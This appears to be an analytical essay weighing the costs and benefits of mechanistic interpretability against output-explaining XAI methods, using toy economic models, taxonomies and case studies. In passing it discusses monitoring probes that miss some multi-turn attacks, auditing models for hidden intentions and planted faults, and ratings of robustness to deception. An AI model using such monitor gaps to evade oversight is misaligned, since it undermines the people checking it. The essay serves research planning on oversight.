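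Anthropic chooses which of these analyses to run and publish, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Its AI models also do much of the analysis. For Opus 5, one version of Claude investigated the conversations and another sorted the findings before people reviewed them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this criticism of that earlier card, noting that evaluators from the same family as the model may agree because they share its assumptions.

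Outside checks exist but have not yet tested the claims about internals. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, examined Opus 5.5 before its release. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR examined whether the model speeds up AI research and did not try to judge whether it is aligned. An outsider would need the model's activations to test the claims about internals.

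### Hypotheses from scientific models

Scientists use neural networks to predict things they don't yet understand, and an explanation of the network might suggest how nature works. Hu and colleagues warn that a mechanism found in such a model is at first only a source of hypotheses, because a network can predict data well without copying the process that produced them. Scientists then have to test those hypotheses with evidence that doesn't depend on the network.

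BPNet is a neural network that predicts where certain proteins attach to DNA in mouse stem cells. In *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) used feature attribution to find the short DNA sequences that influenced its predictions. They then gave the network artificial DNA with these sequences at different distances from each other. The predictions suggested that one protein, Nanog, prefers sites spaced by about one turn of the DNA helix, and that some proteins help others bind without being helped equally in return. The team used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to mutate binding sites in living cells, and the results supported the predicted cooperation.

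Hu and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, and an output-explaining method supplied the first step. The team never traced a circuit, but they planned a series of experiments in which each result guided the next, which Kästner and Crook consider the mark of mechanistic research. The case suggests that this planning may matter more than whether the tools examine the network's internals.

One example from cosmology did use a network's internal parts. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained a network on simulated clumps of dark matter. They designed it so that each object influenced its neighbours through a small internal function, then searched for simple formulas that reproduced that function. They found a new formula that estimates how concentrated dark matter is at a given place from the masses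 nearby. On data unlike the training data, the formula predicted better than the network. This was a real test of the formula, but the data came from the same simulation, so it is weaker evidence about the actual universe. And because the team had designed the network to make this function easy to isolate, their success doesn't show that others could do the same with an ordinary network.

Sparse autoencoders have also been used in biology, though they have so far produced fewer tested hypotheses there. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, studied a small model that generates antibody sequences. They found features for known parts of an antibody and for the genes that encode it. A classifier that used the features identified the parts with 99% accuracy, compared with 98% for one that used the raw activations. Amplifying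 a feature that closely matched a gene often failed to make the model produce antibodies from that gene. A second type of autoencoder gave better control, but its features were harder to interpret. The features correspond to known biology. To confirm a discovery from a new feature, researchers would have to make the antibodies and measure what they do.

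## How theorists should count costs and benefits

Kästner and Crook address part of their argument to theorists, the philosophers and computer scientists who survey XAI and advise on it. They want theorists to include mechanistic discovery in their accounts of the field, along with its particular costs and benefits, so that people can make better choices about what to research. This is easy to justify, because a survey that omits an active line of research is incomplete whether or not the research succeeds. It is harder for a theorist to recommend the research, because that requires estimating what the work would achieve and what the same people could do instead.

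### Methods, explanations and research programmes

Comparisons of the two approaches can go wrong when they compare different kinds of thing. LIME is a method that anyone can apply repeatedly. The account of how ten neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves is an explanation, one finding about one network. Mechanistic interpretability is a research programme, with its own tools and many failed attempts.

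The computing for one LIME explanation costs a few cents, while training the Gemma Scope autoencoders would have cost roughly 105,000 dollars at rental prices. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers using a tool once and the second covers building one. The LIME figure also excludes the labour of inventing LIME and of developing all the attribution methods that nobody uses any more. It is fairer to compare one LIME explanation with answering one more question about a model whose autoencoders are already trained. Mechanistic work still costs far more, but mainly because experts spend hours on each question. That cost could fall quickly if AI agents took over the work, whereas cheaper chips would mostly reduce the cost of training autoencoders. Forecasting the total therefore requires estimating the two costs separately.

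The benefits also depend on the unit being assessed. Researchers can fail to explain a whole network and still produce a method that helps someone else. The probes that now screen conversations with Gemini are useful, although nobody has traced the circuits behind them. A theorist may count them as a benefit of the research programme, but not of circuit explanations.

### How the boundary changes the tally

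Even people who assess the same kind of thing disagree about what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Kästner and Crook look for coordinated investigation, while Barez and colleagues require researchers to examine a network's internals and intervene on them to support causal claims. In their AI Frontiers commentary, Hendrycks and Hiscott list the field's failures but don't formally define it.

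| Work | Kästner and Crook | Hendrycks and Hiscott | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Included | Included, as a failure | Included |
| Representation engineering | Included | Excluded, and recommended instead | Included if researchers intervene |
| Saliency maps | Only as a step in a coordinated study | Included, as a failure | Excluded, though they can suggest where to intervene |
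| Probes without intervention | Only as a step in a coordinated study | Not classified | Excluded |

Williams and colleagues mention another usage, in which the term refers to a community of researchers connected with *Distill* and Anthropic. They prefer a broader usage that includes earlier work on language and vision.

These differences in definition change the results. Adebayo and colleagues found that one kind of saliency map hardly changed when they randomised the network. Hendrycks and Hiscott count this against mechanistic interpretability, but under Barez and colleagues' definition, it counts against the methods that mechanistic researchers hope to improve on. That definition also excludes the Gemini probes because they only read activations, which removes one of the clearest commercial successes of looking inside a network. An advocate could use a wide definition when listing successes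 and a narrow one when listing failures, and an opponent could do the reverse.

Theorists can record what researchers did before deciding whether to call it reverse-engineering or explaining outputs. They can note whether the researchers used the network's weights or activations, whether they changed anything inside it, and whether they planned their experiments so that one result guided the next. The researchers who built BPNet, for example, planned their experiments this way but explained the network with feature attribution. Readers can then add up the results under any definition and see whether the verdict depends on which one they use.

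It is also unclear whether reverse-engineering or output explanation should get the credit for experiments on a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues consider the usual contrast between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading, because a careful study of odd cases and patterns of failure can suggest or rule out an algorithm the model might use. If such a study saves a team months of searching for the wrong circuit, it is part of the mechanistic work, and its cost should be counted there.

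### Maps of methods and stakeholders

Theorists have usually organised XAI by the people who need explanations or by the type of method. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, organises it by people. Like Kästner and Crook, he starts from the idea that a system is opaque to a particular person. He borrows a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues. When a bank uses software to assess loans, the teller who enters the data is an operator, the employee who decides is an executor, and the applicant is a decision-subject. Past customers whose records trained the model are data-subjects, its developers are creators, and regulators are examiners.

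Zednik matches these roles to questions that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in the study of the mind: what a system does, why, how, and where in the system it happens. A teller mostly needs to know what the inputs and outputs mean. A developer needs to find the variables between input and output and intervene on them. Zednik's account therefore includes research on a network's internals, and he assesses techniques such as probes and the identification of units that detect particular features. He does not treat coordinating many techniques in one investigation as a strategy of its own, and this omission concerns Kästner and Crook.

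Zednik also says little about price, although it matters to the definition of opacity he uses. Under that definition, which comes from Paul Humphreys, a system is essentially opaque to someone who cannot come to know the relevant facts about it. Zednik notes that "cannot" here means cannot in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. On this reading, whether a network is essentially opaque to a hospital depends partly on the hospital's budget.

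When counting benefits, it helps to separate whether a system has a property people want, such as trustworthiness, from whether a person can tell that it does. Langer and colleagues make this distinction in a 2021 paper on what people want from explainable AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies their ideas to the construction industry, calls the first the substantial facet and the second the epistemic facet. In that industry, the person might be a construction manager using software to assess safety risks.

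A theorist who lists "safety" as a benefit of both reverse-engineering a network and explaining its outputs should say whether the system becomes safer or people become better at judging it. An inspector who studies a circuit may become better at judging a system that remains just as dangerous. A probe that blocks attacks can make a system safer without anybody understanding it better. False confidence should be counted as a cost to people's ability to judge the system.

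Classifying by type of method brings other difficulties. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) covers eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and describes four ways of building a taxonomy. Some taxonomies sort methods by how they extract information, some by the kind of result, and some by conceptual dimensions such as whether a method explains one prediction or the whole model. The rest mix these principles. The categories overlap, so LIME belongs with perturbation methods when sorted by how it works and with surrogate models when sorted by what it produces.

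The curve circuit does not fit neatly into any of the three unmixed schemes. In the scheme based on results, the usual categories are feature importance, surrogate models and examples, and the circuit is none of these. In the scheme based on working principle, it is closest to methods that exploit a model's structure, but those typically produce scores for the input features. In the conceptual scheme, it comes after training and applies to a specific type of model, but it explains neither a single prediction nor the whole network.

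Speith notes that authors can add dimensions to the conceptual scheme, and one pair proposes more than 30. So a new category for circuits would be easy to create, but it would not be enough for Kästner and Crook, because mechanistic discovery is a way of combining methods. Similarly, a catalogue of microscopes and stains doesn't describe how biologists worked out cell division. Theorists could add a second kind of entry for whole investigations, giving the methods used, their order, and how each result affected the next step.

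Other authors write guides for choosing a method. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed existing surveys to help people choose a method that suits their use. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) discusses ways to find out what stakeholders need, including treating an explanation as an answer to their questions. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) draws on IEEE P7001, an engineering standard that distinguishes between end users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers.

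The scoresheet also covers whether an explanation comes directly from the model or from a surrogate. This distinction is useful for mechanistic work too, since Anthropic's circuit tracing also uses a surrogate for part of the model.

These guides suit a bank that must choose among existing methods better than they suit a funder deciding whether to spend years on methods that may never work.

### Research worth pursuing

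In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between two decisions that scientists sometimes have to make, which theory to treat as if it were true and which theory to work on. He called these the contexts of acceptance and pursuit, as Fischer explains in *Pursuitworthy Experiments*. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to investigate whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers, there was too little evidence to accept the idea, but it was reasonable to test it.

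Kästner and Crook use the same vocabulary when they say that objections to mechanistic interpretability bear on its "pursuit worthiness in specific cases". They conclude that the approach is at least worth attempting, which is a judgment in the context of pursuit. An engineer who relies on a circuit to certify a weapons scanner needs grounds to accept the result. A result can be too weak for that engineer and still give a researcher good reason to continue.

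The philosopher Nyrup argues in a doctoral thesis that explanatory reasoning mainly gives scientists reasons to pursue a hypothesis. On this view, a circuit that would neatly explain a model's behaviour is worth testing, but the neatness gives little reason to believe in it. This rule is useful here because many incompatible explanations can fit the same small network.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought scientists should also consider what an inquiry costs. Rescher (1976), in *Peirce and the Economy of Research*, argues that this "economy of research" helps with current problems in the philosophy of science. *Rationally warranted promise* develops it into a "virtue-economic" account, which uses a theory's virtues to judge its promise and compares choosing a line of research with health economics. Health economists weigh a treatment's benefits against its cost,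 so they may reject an effective drug if the same money would help more patients elsewhere.

Fischer extends the idea to experiments. He argues that some virtues of an experiment increase what scientists learn, and others reduce the cost. His examples include signal clarity, precision and simplicity. In interpretability, patching one activation between two nearly identical prompts is a simple experiment that a researcher can run in seconds. Training a weight-sparse model gives a much clearer view of a circuit but takes far more computing.

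A funder could still justify almost anything by imagining a large enough payoff. "Worth pursuing" means little unless the theorist says who should do the work, with how much money, instead of what, and for how long. How long is easier to decide here than in some sciences, because an AI company can pay for three months of mechanistic work and then decide again. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* discusses particle colliders, where one decision can shape research for several decades.

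### When an analysis pays for itself

A small calculation with invented figures shows which facts matter most to a company. Suppose it costs 2 million dollars to reverse-engineer the relevant part of the company's first system, and 0.2 million for each further system, because the team can reuse its tools and findings. Each analysis reduces the chance of an accident costing 50 million by one percentage point, beyond what cheaper checks achieve. The expected saving is $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$ million per system, so the net gain after $n$ systems, in millions, is

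$$0.5n - \big[2 + 0.2(n-1)\big] = 0.3n - 1.8.$$

The company breaks even at six systems and gains from the seventh onward. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which adds a pilot study to the row above it.

| Assumption | When the work pays |
|---|---|
| Original figures | From the seventh system |
| Each further system costs 0.6 million | Never |
| An accident costs 500 million | From the first system |
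| The first analysis has a 50% chance of failing, and the company then stops | From the thirteenth system |
| Same risk, but a pilot for 0.3 million shows in advance whether it will fail | From the ninth system |

If each further system costs 0.6 million, the company loses 0.1 million every time it repeats the work, so it can never recover the first 2 million. For a company with many systems, how well findings transfer therefore matters more than how much the first analysis costs. The evidence on transfer is mixed so far.

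The estimated benefit also depends heavily on counting only what the analysis achieves beyond cheaper checks. Suppose the analysis on its own would reduce the chance of an accident by five percentage points, and cheaper checks would achieve four of those. The analysis saves 2.5 million compared with no checks at all, enough to pay for itself on the first system, but only 0.5 million compared with the cheaper checks. An advocate who compares it with no checks therefore overstates the benefit fivefold.

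Nobody has measured the one percentage point. To achieve it, if 10% of systems have a fault that would cause the accident and the company repairs every fault it finds, the analysis has to raise the share of faults found by ten percentage points. In AuditBench, tools that read internals added fewer than seven points even for the group of models where they helped most. So the invented figure is too high for the tools tested there, though a better tool might reach it.

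The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose an accident costs 500 million in total, but the company would pay only 50 million. A company with a single system would then lose money by analysing it, while society as a whole would gain an expected 3 million. That gain would be a reason for a regulator to require the analysis or for a government to fund it. Kästner and Crook argue from the needs of society, so they should count the full 500 million rather than the company's 50 million.

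### Dividing researchers between approaches

A field can pursue both approaches. In a 1990 paper on the division of cognitive labour, the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should distribute its members. Even if everyone agrees on which approach is more promising, the community may do better if some people work on the other, because an extra researcher usually adds less to a crowded approach than to an empty one. On a larger scale, Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* describes Rescher's view that science will meet economic limits well before it exhausts human ingenuity.

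Suppose 100 researchers can work on either output-explaining methods or reverse-engineering. If $n$ choose the former and $m$ the latter, the benefits, in arbitrary units, are

$$10\,(1 - e^{-n/10}) \quad\text{and}\quad 30\,(1 - e^{-m/50}).$$

Reverse-engineering can achieve three times as much in the end but needs five times as many people to get the same fraction of the way. The total is highest when one more researcher would add the same amount to either approach:

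$$e^{-n/10} = 0.6\,e^{-m/50}, \qquad n + m = 100.$$

The best division is about 21 researchers on output-explaining methods and 79 on reverse-engineering. If the maximum benefit of reverse-engineering falls from 30 to 10, the best division shifts only to about 30 and 70. A community that wrongly expected a maximum of 30 and kept the first division would lose just 2% of the total benefit. The best division changes little because the first 30 people working on output-explaining methods achieve most of the benefit those methods can provide, so moving more researchers to them adds little.

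But researchers may not divide themselves this way. Kitcher studied how the pursuit of credit affects their distribution. Suppose the people working on an approach share the credit for its benefits equally, and researchers move to whichever approach offers the larger share.

| Maximum benefit of reverse-engineering | Best division | Total benefit | Division if researchers seek credit | Total benefit |
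|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 and 79 | 32.6 | 29 and 71 | 32.2 |
| 10 | 30 and 70 | 17.0 | 68 and 32 | 14.7 |

When both approaches can eventually achieve the same amount, too many researchers choose the quicker one because they want credit. A funder could then help by paying people to work on the slower one, even if the funder doesn't think it is better.

These results depend on the shape of the curves, which is probably wrong for some purposes. For example, an inspector who needs to rule out every dangerous mechanism gets little from half an explanation. Suppose reverse-engineering achieves nothing until 95 people work on it. A modest disagreement about its benefit can then change the best plan from assigning 95 people to assigning nobody. If the benefit is 10 units, assigning 95 people is best, for a total of 13.9. If the benefit is 5 units, assigning nobody is best, because the total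 is 10 without those 95 people and 8.9 with them.

The calculation also assumes that all 100 researchers must work on one of the two approaches. They could instead develop better tests or train models to behave more safely, and the value of the best alternative is the opportunity cost of their time. Suppose each would produce 0.1 units elsewhere. If reverse-engineering can produce at most 30 units, all 100 should stay, because even the last researcher adds about 0.12 units. If it can produce at most 10, then 23 should work on output-explaining methods, 35 on reverse-engineering and 42 in other fields.

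This helps clarify the dispute with Hendrycks and Hiscott, who want mechanistic research to have fewer resources. A lower estimate of the payoff barely changes the recommendation when the alternative is more work on attribution, but it cuts the mechanistic group by more than half when there are good alternatives outside the two approaches. Barez and colleagues accept that heavy investment in mechanistic work could delay other safeguards, and they advise investors to estimate how much safety the money would add compared with its other uses. They also count the loss from waiting, because a society that demands complete understanding of a system before deploying it goes without its benefits in the meantime.

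Opportunity cost matters more for people than for chips. A laboratory can usually rent more computing, but it can't quickly hire another researcher with years of experience in tracing circuits. The opportunity cost of such a researcher's week is the value of the other work she would have done, which may be much more than her salary.

### Models built to be understood

Both approaches start with a trained network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should instead train a model that people can read. In one of her examples, three rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program for assessing defendants. Zednik mentions avoiding opaque models but sets that option aside, as do many comparisons of methods for explaining them.

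Speith reports the common view that readable models are less accurate, and Rudin's reply that they can solve most, if not all, machine-learning problems satisfactorily if developers have enough time and expertise. A company that follows Rudin therefore still has to pay analysts to find a good readable model, instead of paying researchers to explain an unreadable one.

Adding this option can change the answer for the company in the earlier example. Suppose a readable model costs an extra 0.3 million per system, is equally accurate, and reduces the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The company then gains 0.2 million on every system, starting with the first. Reverse-engineering produces a net gain from the seventh system, but becomes the better choice only from the nineteenth, when $0.3n - 1.8$ exceeds $0.2n$. If the readable model is less accurate and its extra errors cost more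 than 0.2 million per system, it isn't worth building.

Readable models are a realistic choice for loan decisions, where the data fit in a table. They lose their advantage as they grow, because a model with many rules may need explaining too, as Speith notes. Nobody has a readable model that matches the ability of a system that holds conversations and writes programs.

Developers can also build networks that are partly readable. A concept bottleneck model must base its decision on concepts that people chose in advance. A network that grades knee X-rays might first estimate features such as bone spurs and then calculate the grade from those estimates. A doctor can correct a wrong estimate and see the grade change. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy falls if the list of concepts leaves out something relevant. Newer versions recover the accuracy by letting additional information through,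 but people can't interpret that information. The approach is also unsuited to finding faults that nobody thought to list. Weight-sparse models don't have this limit, because they learn their own features, but they are very expensive to train.

Given Rudin's option, Kästner and Crook's argument applies to fewer cases. High stakes alone don't justify reverse-engineering a network if a readable model could do the same task. The argument is strongest for systems that are both dangerous and too capable to replace with something simpler, which are also the hardest to reverse-engineer.

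### Choosing and combining research programmes

Barez and colleagues offer a framework for choosing among six orientations within interpretability research. The table gives some of their ratings.

| Orientation | Aim | Expected impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Improve safety now without complete understanding | Short-term | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Understand all the causes of a model's behaviour | Long-term | Low | High |
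| Developmental | Explain how mechanisms form during training | Long-term | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and control behaviour through training | Medium-term | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Medium-term | High | Low |
| Automated | Analyse models at scale with software | Short-term | Medium | Low |

They recommend the pragmatic orientation to teams that want immediate safety measures, and the ambitious one to teams whose main goal is a long-term guarantee that a model will not cause harm. Introspective methods suit people who want to give ordinary users explanations, and automated methods suit analyses too large for human investigators. They also say that teams can combine orientations.

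This divide-and-conquer strategy matches each research programme to a purpose. It helps a team with a clear purpose and a fixed budget find a suitable style of work. It is less useful to a funder, because the ratings don't include costs or probabilities. Some of the ratings are also forecasts. The ambitious orientation gets "high" for robustness to deception, although Barez and colleagues say its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. A team that needs a guarantee may have good reason to want a complete explanation but little chance of getting one. Barez and colleagues describe allocating resources across the orientations as an open, non-technical challenge.

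Their survey also lists cases where mechanistic analysis is most needed, such as checking for hidden intentions, confirming that a model lacks an ability, or giving guarantees beyond the tested inputs. But they point out that better training may remove some of the faults that now require direct study of internals, and that researchers disagree about whether it will. A theorist should therefore put a date on any claim that mechanistic understanding is necessary.

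Kästner and Crook expect the two approaches to support each other. Mechanistic researchers can use attribution as a tool, and their findings may show which existing method suits a given situation. Researchers already do the first when they use gradients to find the important connections in a circuit. But whether two methods are complementary is an empirical question. They complement each other for a given purpose only if dividing the budget between them works better than spending it all on the better one. In the trojan experiment, combining all nine image-synthesis tools brought no significant gain, and in AuditBench some extra tools made results worse.

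Running cheap tests first and reverse-engineering only the systems they mark as suspicious may work better than using every method on every system. Suppose the company has 20 systems and cheap tests mark two as suspicious. Reverse-engineering would reduce the chance of an accident by seven percentage points in each of those two and by a third of a point in each of the other 18, which still averages one point per system. Analysing all 20 saves 10 million and costs 5.8 million, for a net gain of 4.2 million. Analysing only the two suspicious ones saves 7 million and costs 2.2 million, for a net gain of 4.8 million. This works only if the cheap tests detect the dangerous systems, so the company might also analyse one or two of the others, chosen at random, to check.

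### What a sound account should report

Theorists could make comparisons much more useful by reporting the same facts about every piece of work, whichever approach it takes. Here are two entries based on published results.

| What to report | Curve circuit in InceptionV1 | Selected Gemini probe |
|---|---|---|
| What is assessed | One explanation | A monitoring method |
| Use of internals | Traced weights and rebuilt the circuit by hand | Reads activations |
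| Share of the problem covered | About 1% of the parameters | Requests for help with cyberattacks |
| Best evidence | The handmade copy responds much like the original | Weighted error of 2.64% |
| Cheaper or rival option | Kästner and Crook compare it with none | Prompted language models, with errors from 2.04% to 3.71% |
| Cost of one more use | Unknown | Under a ten-thousandth of the cost of the two larger language models |
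| Known gap | Most of the network | Misses 26% of multi-turn attacks |

Theorists should also count labour, including failed attempts, even if they can only give a range. They should mark missing numbers as "unknown", because readers tend to treat an unmentioned cost as zero. They should list observed benefits separately from expected ones, and give each expected benefit a probability and a date. They should also say who bears the costs and who benefits, and repeat the comparison under at least one rival definition of mechanistic interpretability.

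A theorist who recommends a line of research should also say what result would lead them to withdraw the recommendation. For example, a funder might pay for a year of work on circuits, then plant faults in a model and ask two groups of investigators to find them. One group would use the new tools and the other would use the best prompting methods, with equal time and money. If the group with the new tools found no more faults than the other, the funder would move most of the money elsewhere but keep funding a small team in case the tools improved.
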